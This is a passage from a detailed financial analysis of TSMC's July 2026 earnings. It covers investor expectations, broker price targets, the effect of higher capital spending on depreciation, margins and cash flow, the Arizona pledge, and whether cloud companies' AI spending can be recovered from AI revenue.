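Growth of 14.7% a year was also much less than analysts were predicting. The Bloomberg consensus in KGI's *一百分的財報，但市場期待更多* (16 July 2026) was for earnings of NT$129 a share in 2027 and NT$161 in 2028. If TSMC managed that, its earnings would have to grow only about 7% a year after 2028 to reach NT$199 in 2031. Investors paying NT$2,470 were therefore not assuming that the AI boom would continue at full speed. They expected growth to slow sharply after 2028, wanted a return well above 10% for the risk, or thought the analysts were too optimistic.

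The price still left investors exposed to a real slump. If earnings in 2031 were back at NT$100 a share, the same calculation would give a price of about NT$1,240, half what the shares cost on 16 July.

### What investors hoped to hear

*TSMC earnings call could signal how long the AI boom can keep* (Chen, 2026) reported that, a week before the results, the market was already watching for TSMC to raise its revenue, spending and margin targets again. TSMC raised its revenue and spending targets but not its margin target.

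The published consensus only partly reflects these hopes. Some analysts update their forecasts late, and the fund managers who own many of the shares keep theirs private. The press usually learns what fund managers expect from brokers who talk to them, so those figures are rough.

| | Published consensus or general expectation | More optimistic forecasts | TSMC's July guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
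| Revenue growth, 2026 | 35% to 40% | close to 40% | slightly above 40% |
| Capital spending, 2026 | $53.6 billion | $55 billion to $56 billion | $60 billion to $64 billion |
| Gross margin, third quarter | 65.9% | 67.5% to nearly 70% | 65% to 67% |

TSMC raised its revenue growth forecast by about ten percentage points, but investors had expected most of the increase. *华尔街点评台积电财报*, an article by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put the general expectation at 35% to 40%. KGI had been forecasting almost 40% since 1 July. The new guidance was higher than both, but it exceeded KGI's forecast by at most one or two percentage points.

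Investors expected TSMC to raise capital spending, but not by this much. On 30 June Morgan Stanley expected the company to raise both its revenue and its spending guidance, according to TechNews' *預期將調升 2026 年營收與資本支出，大摩給台積電 2,888 元目標價* (2026). The midpoint of the new plan, $62 billion, was $8.4 billion, or 16%, above the $53.6 billion consensus that Qasim and Tyagi recorded. But the consensus had not caught up with TSMC's April guidance, which pointed to the upper end of its $52 billion to $56 billion range, according to KGI's *N3 大擴產* (2026). Measured from $56 billion, the surprise was $6 billion.

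The margin forecast was the main disappointment, even though its midpoint of 66% matched the published consensus almost exactly. Morgan Stanley had expected 67.5%, and some fund managers had hoped for nearly 70%, according to 李. Four points of margin on revenue of $45.2 billion is $1.8 billion, so an investor who had expected 70% had to cut their estimate of the quarter's operating profit by about 7%. For an investor who had expected Morgan Stanley's 67.5%, the cut was less than 3%.

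The second quarter's margin also fell short of some forecasts. At 67.7% it beat the consensus, but JPMorgan had forecast 69.5% and KGI 68.7%. In a report whose title translates as "a perfect score, but the market expected more", KGI wrote that investors might be slightly disappointed because the results were not clearly better than expected and doubts about margins remained.

### Brokers' ratings and price targets

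A price target is a broker's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in twelve months. KGI and Goldman Sachs raised their targets for TSMC after the results. Neither the round-up by 李 nor TrendForce's *TSMC After Earnings Call* (2026) includes a recommendation to sell.

Goldman Sachs was already positive before the call. On 3 July it expected demand from AI accelerators and server processors to exceed supply in 2027 and TSMC to expand faster and raise prices, according to TechNews' *2027 年需求動能續強！高盛重申買台積電，目標價上看 3,000 元* (2026). After the call, Goldman Sachs pointed to the stronger guidance in *The720* (2026) and said it thought TSMC could now foresee demand into 2030.

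Morgan Stanley attributed the margin shortfall to early depreciation on the 2-nanometre node and the cost of new factories abroad. JPMorgan called it a one-off reset and expected TSMC to keep its gross margin above 60% in the long run. Both advised clients to buy if worries about margins pushed the shares down. UBS read the spending plan as a strong signal because TSMC has rarely raised its annual budget mid-year.

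In the United States, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson called the extra spending "highly bullish", according to Webull's *Taiwan Semiconductor Posts 34% Q2 Revenue Growth; Analyst Raises Price Target*. Wedbush also raised its price target and kept its "outperform" rating, according to Miami Herald's *TSMC hikes 2026 guidance as AI demand outpaces capacity* (2026). Wedbush's analysts argued that demand for processors to run AI agents would spread the benefits across more chip designers.

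The research company Morningstar publishes a fair value, its estimate of what a share is worth now, instead of a twelve-month target. It raised this estimate to $534 per ADR in *Taiwan Semiconductor Earnings*, from $428 in April's *TSMC earnings*.

| Firm | Rating | Before 16 July | After 16 July | Latest figure compared with the share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGI | increase holdings | NT$3,000 | NT$3,200 | 30% higher |
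| Goldman Sachs | buy | NT$3,000 | NT$3,100 | 26% higher |
| Morgan Stanley | overweight | NT$2,888 | – | 17% higher |
| D.A. Davidson | buy | – | $500 per ADR | about 18% higher |
| Morningstar | three stars | $428 per ADR (April) | $534 per ADR | about 26% higher |

The comparisons use prices of NT$2,470 for the Taipei shares and about $425 for the ADR. According to Webull, the ADR was more than 11% below its 30 June high of $479.

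KGI's price target of NT$3,200 is 20 times the NT$160 a share that it expects TSMC to earn between mid-2027 and mid-2028. At NT$2,470, the shares already cost 20.4 times KGI's earnings forecast for the next twelve months. Because the target assumes no increase in the multiple, the 30% gain depends entirely on earnings growing by about a third within a year.

Price targets can also rise without any news. On 1 July KGI raised its target from NT$2,600 to NT$3,000. It still valued the shares at 20 times earnings, but switched to the average of its 2027 and 2028 earnings forecasts. Using its 2027 forecast alone would have given a target of about NT$2,630, so most of the increase came from including its 2028 forecast.

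Brokers have commercial reasons to favour buy ratings. They earn commission when clients trade, and more clients can act on advice to buy than on advice to sell, which is useful mainly to those who already own the share. Many brokers belong to banks that want fees from the companies the brokers rate, and analysts who offend executives risk losing access to them. KGI discloses that companies in its group may hold shares in the firms it covers and provide services to them. Morningstar mostly sells data and research to investors, so it has less to gain from a high valuation.

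For this reason, changes in brokers' profit forecasts are more informative than their ratings. Those forecasts rose while the shares fell. KGI raised its 2027 estimate by 6%, to NT$139.22 a share. The shares traded at 18.8 times its old estimate on 16 July and 16.4 times its new one a day later. Lower published forecasts can't explain that drop. Fund managers may already have been more optimistic than the analysts, or they may have become less willing to pay for profits after 2028. Some were also selling for reasons that had little to do with TSMC.

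### The case that the shares were fully priced

The rise in TSMC's share price relative to its profit is a better argument than any rating. The shares closed at NT$1,130 on results day in July 2025, or 18 times annualised earnings. A year later they traded at 25 times. The price had risen by 119%, while earnings excluding the Vanguard gain had risen by 63%. The rest of the increase came from investors paying a third more for each dollar of profit. If they went back to paying 18 times earnings, the shares would fall to about NT$1,840 even if TSMC earned just as much.

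Faster growth justifies a higher multiple as long as it lasts, and investors had begun to doubt that it would. The investment newsletter *台積電交出滿分法說,半導體為什麼反而大跌?* (learninvestnote, 2026) argued that the question was no longer whether AI demand was real but whether it would earn a sufficient return. It said the July results showed that sustaining TSMC's growth would take more capital than people had assumed. The Miami Herald article similarly argued that beating forecasts and raising guidance was no longer enough if the spending needed to sustain growth also rose. Neither estimated what the shares should cost instead.

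Morningstar estimated the ADR's fair value at $428 in April. By that estimate, the ADR was 12% too expensive at its June high and about fully priced after the results. Morningstar still showed three stars in July, the rating it gives to shares that trade close to fair value. That rating fits $428 much better than $534, so it probably predates the increase in Morningstar's estimate.

Morningstar based its 25% increase in fair value on its belief that hyperscalers would keep spending heavily for years, and it thought the market was too worried about how they and others were financing data centres. A reader who doubts this has little reason to accept the increase. An investor buying at about $425 was getting no discount to the older estimate.

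### Reactions to earlier results

TSMC's shares had also fallen after good results in April, though they rose in January. The table compares the three reports of 2026. The July profit figure leaves out the Vanguard gain.

| | 15 January | 16 April | 16 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei shares since the previous results day | +14% | +23% | +18% |
| Profit compared with consensus | +8% | +6% | about +3% |
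| Gross margin forecast for the next quarter | far above expectations | above expectations | in line with consensus, below many hopes |
| Capital spending plan | $52–56 billion; $46–50 billion expected | upper end of the same range | $60–64 billion; $53.6 billion expected |
| ADR that night | +4.4% | −3.1% | −2.3% |
| Taipei shares the next day | +3.0% | −2.6% | −7.3% |

The January reaction suggests that capital spending alone doesn't explain the July fall. According to KGI's *好得離譜* (2026), the January capital spending plan also exceeded expectations, by about 12% at the midpoint, compared with 16% in July. Investors still bought the shares in January. An analyst quoted by Focus Taiwan said they took the figures to mean that AI demand was robust.

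The two reports differ most clearly on margins. In January TSMC planned to spend more and also to keep more of each dollar of sales. It forecast a first-quarter gross margin of 63% to 65%, when the market had expected 55% to 60% for the year. In July it again planned to spend more but forecast a lower margin than in the quarter just ended.

April fits less well, because the shares fell even though the margin forecast was better than expected. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news, attributed the fall to profit-taking after a steep rise. The shares had gained almost 7% in the week before the April results. In July, by contrast, they slipped from NT$2,505 on the 1st to NT$2,470 on the 16th.

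July's fall in Taipei was unusually large, but most of it came from the wider market. In April, the shares fell NT$55 to NT$2,030 while the Taiex lost only 0.9%, based on closing prices in *TSMC Drops 55 NTD, Taiwan Stocks Fall 327 Points to Lose 37,000-Point* (Chiang, 2026). TSMC's fall alone would have lowered the index by more than that, so the other companies must have risen slightly on average. TSMC did about three percentage points worse than the other companies in April, but only about 1.5 points worse in July. By that measure, investors reacted more negatively to the April results. But the shares recovered, gaining 22% from NT$2,030 by the next results day.

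## How higher capital spending affects TSMC's profit and cash

TSMC raised its spending plan and forecast a lower margin on the same afternoon, but the first mostly did not cause the second. A new machine reduces TSMC's cash when TSMC pays for it, but reduces its profit only once the machine is ready for use and depreciation begins. It lowers gross margin most if customers then order too few wafers to keep it busy. The depreciation that lowered margins in 2026 came largely from equipment TSMC had ordered before July.

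### How much the budget rose

In July, TSMC set a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion, $8 billion above its January range. The midpoint was about $6 billion above the roughly $56 billion it had indicated in April. On the July call, a KGI analyst rounded the year's increase up to "almost" $10 billion.

The bigger increase had come in January, when the midpoint of TSMC's plan was $13 billion above its 2025 capital spending. TrendForce put that spending at $40.9 billion, up from $29.8 billion in 2024.

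TSMC had spent less than half of its 2026 capital budget by the end of June. It spent about $11.1 billion in the first quarter and $15.7 billion in the second, which leaves between $33 billion and $37 billion for the second half.

LSEG's transcript of the July call gives the division of the budget. The dollar amounts here use the midpoint of $62 billion.

| Purpose | Share of budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
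| Advanced process technologies | 70% to 80% | $43 billion to $50 billion |
| Specialty technologies | about 10% | about $6 billion |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other | 10% to 20% | $6 billion to $12 billion |

MarketBeat's account of the January call gives the same percentages, so they don't show what the extra money is for. A Goldman Sachs analyst asked how much went to packaging alone. Wei replied that TSMC moves money to whichever stage is holding up production, and that chip-testing machines had become scarce.

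Wei gave two reasons for the increase. The main one was that demand kept rising and customers were pressing TSMC for capacity. The other was higher prices for tools, the machines that process wafers. He didn't say how much each contributed, which matters because only spending on extra capacity brings in more revenue. If tool makers had raised prices by 5%, for example, and the whole $56 billion went on tools, the same machines would cost $2.8 billion more. That would account for nearly half of the $6 billion rise since April without increasing the number of wafers TSMC could process.

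### From cash to depreciation

In its 2025 annual accounts, TSMC gives machinery a useful life of five years and buildings 10 to 20 years. It spreads an asset's cost evenly over those years, starting when the asset is ready for its intended use. Until then, the spending appears on the balance sheet as unfinished equipment and construction and does not reduce profit.

The delay was obvious in the first half of 2026, when capital spending rose 35% from a year earlier, to NT$847 billion, but depreciation stayed at about NT$360 billion, according to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). New machines were adding to depreciation while older ones were reaching the end of their five-year depreciation period. Those older machines can keep processing wafers without adding to depreciation. By January, TSMC had depreciated 77% of the original cost of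 its machinery.

Depreciation then began to climb, from NT$163 billion in the first quarter to NT$196 billion in the second, a rise of 20%. During the half-year TSMC classed another NT$1,135 billion of machinery as ready for use, more than three times as much as in the first half of 2025. Spread over five years, that adds NT$57 billion of depreciation a quarter. The second-quarter figure already included part of this, and more old machines would become fully depreciated, but depreciation still had much further to rise.

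MarketBeat reported that in January Huang expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of 2-nanometre production. Depreciation was flat in the first half, so nearly all of the forecast increase had to come in the second. If depreciation was spread evenly across 2025, an 18% rise for 2026 would mean about NT$244 billion in each of the last two quarters. Huang made the forecast six months before TSMC raised its capital budget to $60 billion or more.

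### What an extra $8 billion costs

A rough estimate of the July increase treats all of it as machinery:

- $8 billion ÷ 5 years = $1.6 billion of depreciation a year.
- $122.4 billion × 1.40 = $171 billion, TSMC's 2026 revenue if it grows 40% from the 2025 figure that SemiWiki quotes.
- $1.6 billion ÷ $171 billion = 0.9 percentage points of margin.

On revenue of $160 billion, roughly what the April growth forecast implied, the cost would be one full point.

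Even 0.9 points is probably too high, because some of the money will go on buildings, which last longer than machines. Buildings made up about a fifth of the assets TSMC brought into use in the first half, and at that share the added yearly depreciation would be about $1.4 billion. The increase from April's $56 billion was only $6 billion, which would mean a reduction of 0.7 points even if all of it went on machinery. Many of the machines will also enter use in 2027 or later, when TSMC expects to have more revenue to spread the cost over.

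One year's extra spending therefore has a small effect on profit, but a permanently higher budget would have a much larger one. At the second-quarter rate, TSMC's depreciation is about $25 billion a year. If it spent $62 billion every year, depreciation would gradually rise towards $62 billion, because in the long run a company writes off as much as it spends.

Depreciation was 15.4% of revenue in the second quarter. For annual depreciation of $62 billion to be the same share, TSMC would need revenue of about $400 billion, which means growing 18.5% a year for five years after 2026. That is about half its recent pace, but few companies of its size have grown that fast for so long. If revenue stayed at its 2026 level of $171 billion, depreciation would be 36% of revenue and the operating margin would be about 20 points lower. TSMC would presumably cut its budget well before depreciation reached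 that share, but it couldn't cut the depreciation on machines it had already bought. Huang declined to give a three-year budget but said spending would keep rising.

### When the factories are not full

Underused factories hurt margins because TSMC has to depreciate its machines whether or not they are running. In the second quarter, depreciation made up NT$184 billion, or 45%, of the cost of making its products. The rest was wages, materials, power and other costs, only some of which fall when a factory processes fewer wafers.

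The table starts from the second quarter, for which Qasim and Tyagi put factory use at 96.6%, and assumes that revenue falls in line with the number of wafers. The middle column treats only depreciation as fixed, while the last treats every production cost as fixed, so the real result should lie between the two.

| Factory use | Gross margin if only depreciation is fixed | Gross margin if all costs are fixed |
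|---|---|---|
| 96.6% (second quarter) | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| 77% (a fifth fewer wafers) | 64.1% | 59.7% |
| 58% (two-fifths fewer wafers) | 58.1% | 46.2% |

Gross profit would fall much faster than the margin. With a fifth fewer wafers, gross profit would drop by 24% to 30%. The calculation also assumes unchanged prices, which is optimistic because customers usually ask for discounts when they can choose among idle factories.

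The extra $8 billion hardly affects these results. If 2026 revenue were a fifth lower, depreciation on that spending would reduce margin by 1.2 percentage points rather than 0.9. The main risks in a slump are lost sales and the depreciation on everything TSMC has built over the previous five years.

### The lower margin forecast

TSMC forecast a third-quarter gross margin of 66% at the midpoint, 1.7 points below the second-quarter figure. Huang attributed the drop mainly to the 2-nanometre node, which he expected to take 3 to 4 points off the margin in the second half of the year. A new production line incurs its full depreciation while it is still making few wafers, and more of its early chips are faulty.

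If 2-nanometre production lowers the margin by 3.5 points but the margin falls by only 1.7, other factors must add 1.8 points. Huang expected strong demand and cost savings to do that. The exchange rate also helps a little. TSMC based its forecast on NT$32 to the US dollar, compared with an average of NT$31.601 in the second quarter. It earns nearly all its revenue in US dollars, so a weaker New Taiwan dollar raises its revenue in local currency by more than its costs. This would add only 0.4 points to the margin even if all TSMC's costs were in New Taiwan dollars.

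The margin loss of 3 to 4 points was not obviously worse than TSMC's January forecast. According to MarketBeat, Huang then expected 2-nanometre production to lower the full-year margin by 2 to 3 points, starting in the second half. The second half should bring in about 56% of 2026 revenue, so losing 3 to 4 points in that period would lower the full-year margin by 1.7 to 2.2 points. Investors who missed that the two forecasts covered different periods would have concluded that the problem had grown.

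Factories outside Taiwan also reduce the margin. Huang repeated that they would lower it by 2 to 3 points in the early years of the expansion and 3 to 4 points later. The second-quarter margin of 67.7% already included part of this reduction, so subtracting the full amount would count that part twice. The further loss is likely to be about one point, spread over several years. Adding the depreciation example to these forecasts would also count some of the reduction twice, because early depreciation is one reason new factories and new nodes are less profitable.

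The margin loss from a new node also tends to shrink as production grows. In January Huang expected the 3-nanometre node to reach the company's average gross margin sometime in 2026. If 2-nanometre production follows the same path, its drag on margins will fade. But TSMC plans to start volume production of A14, the next full generation, in 2028, and that would probably lower margins again at first.

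TSMC's profit can grow even as its margins fall. At the midpoints of its guidance, third-quarter gross profit would be $29.8 billion, up from $27.2 billion in the second quarter. Operating profit would rise more slowly, by about 6%, because TSMC forecast an operating margin of 56% to 58%, down from 60.3%. Only about half of the 3.3-point drop to the midpoint comes from gross margin. The rest comes from research, administration and other items outside the cost of production, which have little to do with how many factories TSMC is building.

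### Free cash flow

The effect on cash was quicker and easier to see. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital spending, was NT$287 billion in the second quarter. TSMC (2026) gave the figures for the two previous quarters in its first-quarter presentation. Subtracting the first-quarter figures from the half-year accounts gives those for the second quarter of 2025.

| NT$ billion | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
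|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 497.1 | 725.5 | 699.0 | 783.4 |
| Capital spending | 297.2 | 356.9 | 350.8 | 496.0 |
| Free cash flow | 199.8 | 368.6 | 348.2 | 287.4 |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 32% | 34% | 31% | 39% |

Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform, reported that second-quarter free cash flow rose 44% to $9.1 billion. That increase is correct compared with a year earlier, but free cash flow fell 17% from the first quarter, even though revenue rose 12%.

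The 39% share is for a single quarter and overstates the change over the year. Capital spending was 33% of revenue in 2025. For 2026, it would have been 35% under the April forecasts of $56 billion in spending and 30% revenue growth, and would be 36% under the July forecasts. TSMC's higher revenue forecast offsets most of the effect of the new spending plan on this share.

TSMC acquired NT$962 billion of property and equipment in the first half but paid only NT$847 billion, so its free cash flow was higher than it would have been if it had paid all its bills immediately. The amount it owed contractors and equipment suppliers rose from NT$178 billion in December to NT$291 billion in June, and it will have to pay this later.

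Some customers also pay TSMC in advance to reserve production capacity. In June it held NT$234 billion (about $7 billion) of these payments, up from NT$190 billion in December. The money isn't revenue yet. If a customer keeps its side of the agreement, the two companies decide whether TSMC refunds the payment or deducts it from later bills. The payments are a sign that customers want capacity enough to put money down for it, but they equal about 12% of the 2026 budget, so TSMC's shareholders carry most of the risk of building too much.

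TSMC can afford higher capital spending for now without financial strain, but it leaves less money for shareholders in the short run. The company paid NT$156 billion in dividends during the second quarter and had more than NT$130 billion of free cash flow left. The dividend is rising, however. The board approved NT$7 a share for each of the first two quarters of 2026, or NT$182 billion per quarter. If free cash flow stayed at its second-quarter level, a payment of that size would leave about NT$106 billion. TSMC also had $110 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, and Hargreaves Lansdown put its cash after debt at $79.4 billion.

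### The extra $100 billion for Arizona

On the July call, Wei also announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona. This brought TSMC's American pledges to $265 billion, according to *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion* (Chan, 2026). That is more than four times the 2026 capital budget, but it includes everything TSMC has promised in Arizona since 2020, whereas the budget is what the company expects to spend worldwide in one year. The 2020 plan was worth $12 billion, according to TSMC's website.

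TSMC had already planned six factories to process wafers, two for advanced packaging and a research centre. Wei said the new money would pay for "probably" four or more additional factories for wafers or packaging. NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, said there would be four, for a total of 12, and attributed the investment to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January. Wei emphasised demand from American customers. Demand and the trade deal probably both played a part, since companies with headquarters in the United States supplied 76% of TSMC's second-quarter revenue, and making chips there may also spare them tariffs.

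TSMC has no fixed timetable for spending the $100 billion it has pledged. Two analysts asked for one, and Wei replied that TSMC had a plan and was trying to speed it up, but that the schedule would depend on the market and on customers. On its website, TSMC says it intends to build the additional factories. Spread evenly over ten years, the $100 billion would be $10 billion a year, or 16% of the 2026 budget; over five years, it would be $20 billion a year, or 32%. Until TSMC commits to dates, it can slow its spending if orders weaken, so the pledge is much less of a burden than $100 billion of signed contracts would be.

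TechSpot published the $265 billion total on 13 July, three days before Wei announced it. The figure probably came from a rumour already circulating. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC considers an additional $100 billion investment into Arizona fabs* reported market talk of an extra $100 billion beyond the existing $165 billion, and gave the same total. There is no evidence that TechSpot took its figure from that article, but the total was easy to calculate and already public before TSMC confirmed it.

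Investors have worried for some time about the cost of producing in the United States. Morningstar's *TSMC Ends 2025 With a Bang as AI Keeps Boosting Profits* mentioned this in January, along with fears of an AI bubble. TSMC has not published a direct comparison of American and Taiwanese factory costs. Its forecast of lost margin comes closest, but it covers Japan and Germany as well as Arizona.

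TSMC's Arizona subsidiary made a profit of NT$36 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the half-year accounts. That was about 43% of the NT$84 billion of goods it sold to its parent, compared with a net margin of about 51% for the whole group, excluding the Vanguard gain. The comparison is weak evidence because the subsidiary sells to its own parent, which presumably bears most of the research costs. The profit is an annual return of about 9.5% on the NT$760 billion that TSMC has put into the subsidiary. Some of that capital is in factories that have not started production, so the working ones must be earning a higher return.

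American subsidies offset part of the cost. Since January the subsidiary has been able to apply for a tax credit worth 35% of its qualifying investment, up from 25%. TSMC deducts grants for equipment from the equipment's recorded cost, which lowers depreciation. With the full credit, a machine that costs $100 is recorded at $65 and depreciates by $13 a year instead of $20. A qualifying investment in Arizona could therefore cost 54% more than the same one in Taiwan without causing higher yearly depreciation. The credit does not cover wages or other running costs, and it is unclear how much of the extra $100 billion would qualify.

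### Whether growth and higher prices can cover the cost

TSMC responds to worries about its budget by arguing that spending has to come before growth. Huang told analysts that higher capital spending "is always correlated" with more opportunities for growth in later years. According to Wei, it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production, so a foundry that waited for orders before building would be years late.

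Recent figures are consistent with Huang's claim. Capital spending rose 37% in 2025, and TSMC expected revenue to grow by slightly more than 40% in 2026. But TSMC bases its budgets on the demand it expects, so spending will come before growth whenever its forecasts are right. A test of the claim would need to include years when TSMC expected growth that never came, and a comparison from the middle of a boom leaves those years out.

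A better test is how much the new machines have to sell. In the second quarter, production costs other than depreciation took about 18% of revenue. If that holds for the extra $8 billion of equipment, with its $1.6 billion of yearly depreciation:

- It covers its production costs with sales of about $1.9 billion a year.
- It also earns a return of 10% a year, before tax and other expenses, with sales of about $2.6 billion.
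- It keeps gross margin at 66% only with sales of about $9.9 billion.

Between the last two figures, the investment lowers TSMC's margin but still makes its shareholders better off. Investors who judge the spending plan by gross margin alone would reject many investments that are worth making. It is more useful to ask whether the machines will be busy for most of their five years, which depends on how long customers keep buying.

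Higher prices could also protect the margin. TSMC would need to charge only 0.9% more across its 2026 sales to recover $1.6 billion a year, and about 2.7% more to restore the margin percentage. It seems well placed to raise prices. Wei said that the gap between demand and supply is very big and that a customer needs about five years to move to another foundry.

A JPMorgan analyst asked about this on the July call, noting that memory makers had become more profitable than TSMC. Wei joked that he envied one memory company's 86% gross margin and would be happy with 68%, almost exactly what TSMC had just reported. He said TSMC was holding back on prices because its customers have to succeed for it to succeed, and they could not survive if it suddenly charged four or five times as much. He added that customers need to be able to trust TSMC, and that he wanted a margin high enough to pay for continued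 expansion.

That argument is good against a fourfold price increase, which nobody had suggested, but much weaker against a 3% increase. Wei did not rule out gradual increases, and Goldman Sachs already expected TSMC to raise prices in 2027.

TSMC also has a commercial interest in limiting price increases. Samsung and Intel both want its customers, and higher prices give chip designers more reason to spend five years moving to a competitor. TSMC depends on a few large customers, and the ten biggest accounted for 84% of the money customers owed it at the end of June. Losing one of them would leave expensive machines idle and cost TSMC far more than a small price increase brings in.

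## Whether TSMC's customers can keep paying for AI chips

How long customers keep ordering from TSMC depends mainly on the budgets of a few cloud companies. Even flat budgets could hurt TSMC's shares, because investors who paid NT$2,470 a share were counting on growth. If the cloud companies spent the same in 2027 as in 2026, TSMC's AI revenue would more or less stop growing.

In *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue*, The Next Web blamed the spending plan for the fall in TSMC's shares. It wrote that investors' mood matched recent warnings from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Man Group and Goldman Sachs, but didn't say what those warnings were. Goldman Sachs' head of equity research doubted that the buyers of AI chips were earning enough from them. Man Group, a hedge fund manager, was worried about risky debt, and the BIS, a bank for central banks, about what an AI bust would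 do to the financial system.

### What the $725 billion covers

On 1 May, Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026) put four American companies' total capital spending for 2026 at $725 billion: $200 billion for Amazon, $190 billion each for Microsoft and Alphabet, and $145 billion for Meta. Alphabet's and Meta's figures are the top of their ranges, so the total is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. TechSpot described the $725 billion as worldwide investment in AI infrastructure, but it covers all capital spending by only these four companies.

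Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026), citing a Financial Times count, puts the four companies' projected spending 77% above 2025's $410 billion. Fortune (2026) estimated that they spent a little over $130 billion in the first quarter, so they would have to average almost $200 billion in each of the other three quarters to reach the total.

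The $725 billion figure is only a rough measure of worldwide AI investment. It leaves out Oracle, the Chinese cloud companies and data centres that other firms finance and lease to hyperscalers. Bahure's personal research page, *The economics of the AI boom*, starts from a lower estimate of $646 billion and gets $786 billion after adding data centres financed off the hyperscalers' balance sheets. For example, Meta leases its $27 billion Hyperion campus in Louisiana from a joint venture it formed with the asset manager Blue Owl. The venture owns the campus and owes the debt, so the cost never appears in Meta's capital spending. The $725 billion also includes spending that has little to do with AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

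Some of the total is also higher prices. Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that most of Meta's latest increase came from component costs, particularly memory, and Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to dearer memory chips. That money buys no extra wafers from TSMC. (Accounting matters too. Later in July, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft had reduced its $190 billion to $175 billion by reclassifying some leases, without changing what it would actually spend.)

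### The revenue needed to recover it

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, argued in the bank's *Will the Corporate Investment in AI Pay Off?* (2026) that chip companies are supposed to thrive when their customers thrive. He called it "unprecedented and unsustainable" that they were making record profits while AI developers and hyperscalers burned through cash and most businesses that bought AI tools had yet to earn a return. The article cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, among other reports, as evidence that these businesses lacked returns.

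To estimate roughly how much revenue the 2026 spending needs, suppose that two-thirds of the $725 billion goes on chips and servers that last five years, and the rest on buildings and power equipment that last 15. Suppose also that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue, leaving a 60% cash margin to recover the investment.

- $483 billion ÷ 5 = $97 billion a year for chips and servers.
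- $242 billion ÷ 15 = $16 billion a year for buildings and power.
- ($97 billion + $16 billion) ÷ 0.60 = $188 billion of revenue a year.

Microsoft gave the two-thirds share for its own spending at the end of July, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. Microsoft was then depreciating its data-centre buildings over 15 years. The server life and the cash margin are assumptions, so the table uses different values for each.

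| Server life | Cash margin | Yearly revenue to recover the cost | Yearly revenue to earn 10% a year as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 60% | $188 billion | $265 billion |
| 6 years | 60% | $161 billion | $238 billion |
| 3 years | 60% | $295 billion | $377 billion |
| 5 years | 40% | $282 billion | $398 billion |

Three companies' AI revenue, in the latest figures available by mid-July, came to about $114 billion a year:

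- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had passed $47 billion in May, according to Anthropic (2026).
- Microsoft reported more than $37 billion for its AI business in the quarter to March.
- OpenAI had apparently just passed $30 billion, according to the technology analyst Evans (2026).

All three are run rates, which turn a recent period's sales into a yearly figure. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription revenue, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Over the past year, a company growing this fast will have earned much less than its run rate.

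The three figures also can't simply be added together. Microsoft's probably includes what OpenAI pays it for computing. Evans points out that Anthropic counts its sales before subtracting payments to the cloud partners that run its models, while OpenAI counts them after. The list also leaves out Google, Amazon and Meta. Alphabet (2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% from a year earlier to $20 billion in the first quarter, an increase of about $31 billion at a yearly rate. AI was the largest source of that growth, though some of the money came from AI developers whose own sales are already in the list.

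Comparing $114 billion with $188 billion is slightly unfair to the AI companies, because most of the equipment in the 2026 budgets was not yet running. On the same assumptions, recovering the $410 billion spent in 2025 would take about $106 billion a year. AI revenue in mid-2026 was roughly enough to do that, with almost nothing left for equipment bought earlier or later.

The amount needed also rises every year that the building continues. If the four companies spend another $725 billion in 2027, three years of equipment will need about $480 billion of yearly revenue. Microsoft's AI revenue was growing 123% a year. At that pace, $114 billion would become about $380 billion in eighteen months, which isn't enough. Anthropic's run rate had gone from $9 billion to $47 billion in about five months, and if all AI revenue grew like that it would pass $480 billion before the end of 2026. The argument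 about returns is largely an argument over which of these growth rates is more typical. (Anthropic kept growing, and by August its run rate was above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026).)

Goldman strategist Ben Snider used a stricter test in January, according to Fortune (2026). The big technology companies had been earning profits two to three times their investments. To keep that ratio while spending $500 billion a year, they would need yearly profits of $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion. But a hyperscaler can earn less than it used to and still have good reason to buy chips, so Snider's test is more useful for judging hyperscalers' shares than TSMC's orders.

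Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, disagreed with the sceptics. He said the AI economy was healthy and recent revenue growth justified the spending. Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses were profitable, which weakens the claim that only chip companies are making money. Google Cloud's operating income more than tripled to $7 billion in the first quarter, a margin of 33%, and Amazon (2026) reported $14.2 billion for its cloud business, up from $11.5 billion. But the cloud companies depreciate their servers over several years, as TSMC does its machines, so first-quarter profits reflected very little of the 2026 spending.

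Covello acknowledges a mixed forecasting record. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast from June, Covello admitted having underestimated how quickly consumers would take up AI. Covello had also expected hyperscalers to cut spending if their shares lagged the market for long, but the shares lagged and the companies spent more. Covello thought this made the economics even more doubtful, and attributed the spending to fear of missing out at every level of the supply chain. For TSMC's shareholders, this means customers can earn poor returns for years before they cut orders.

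### Whether the returns are only late

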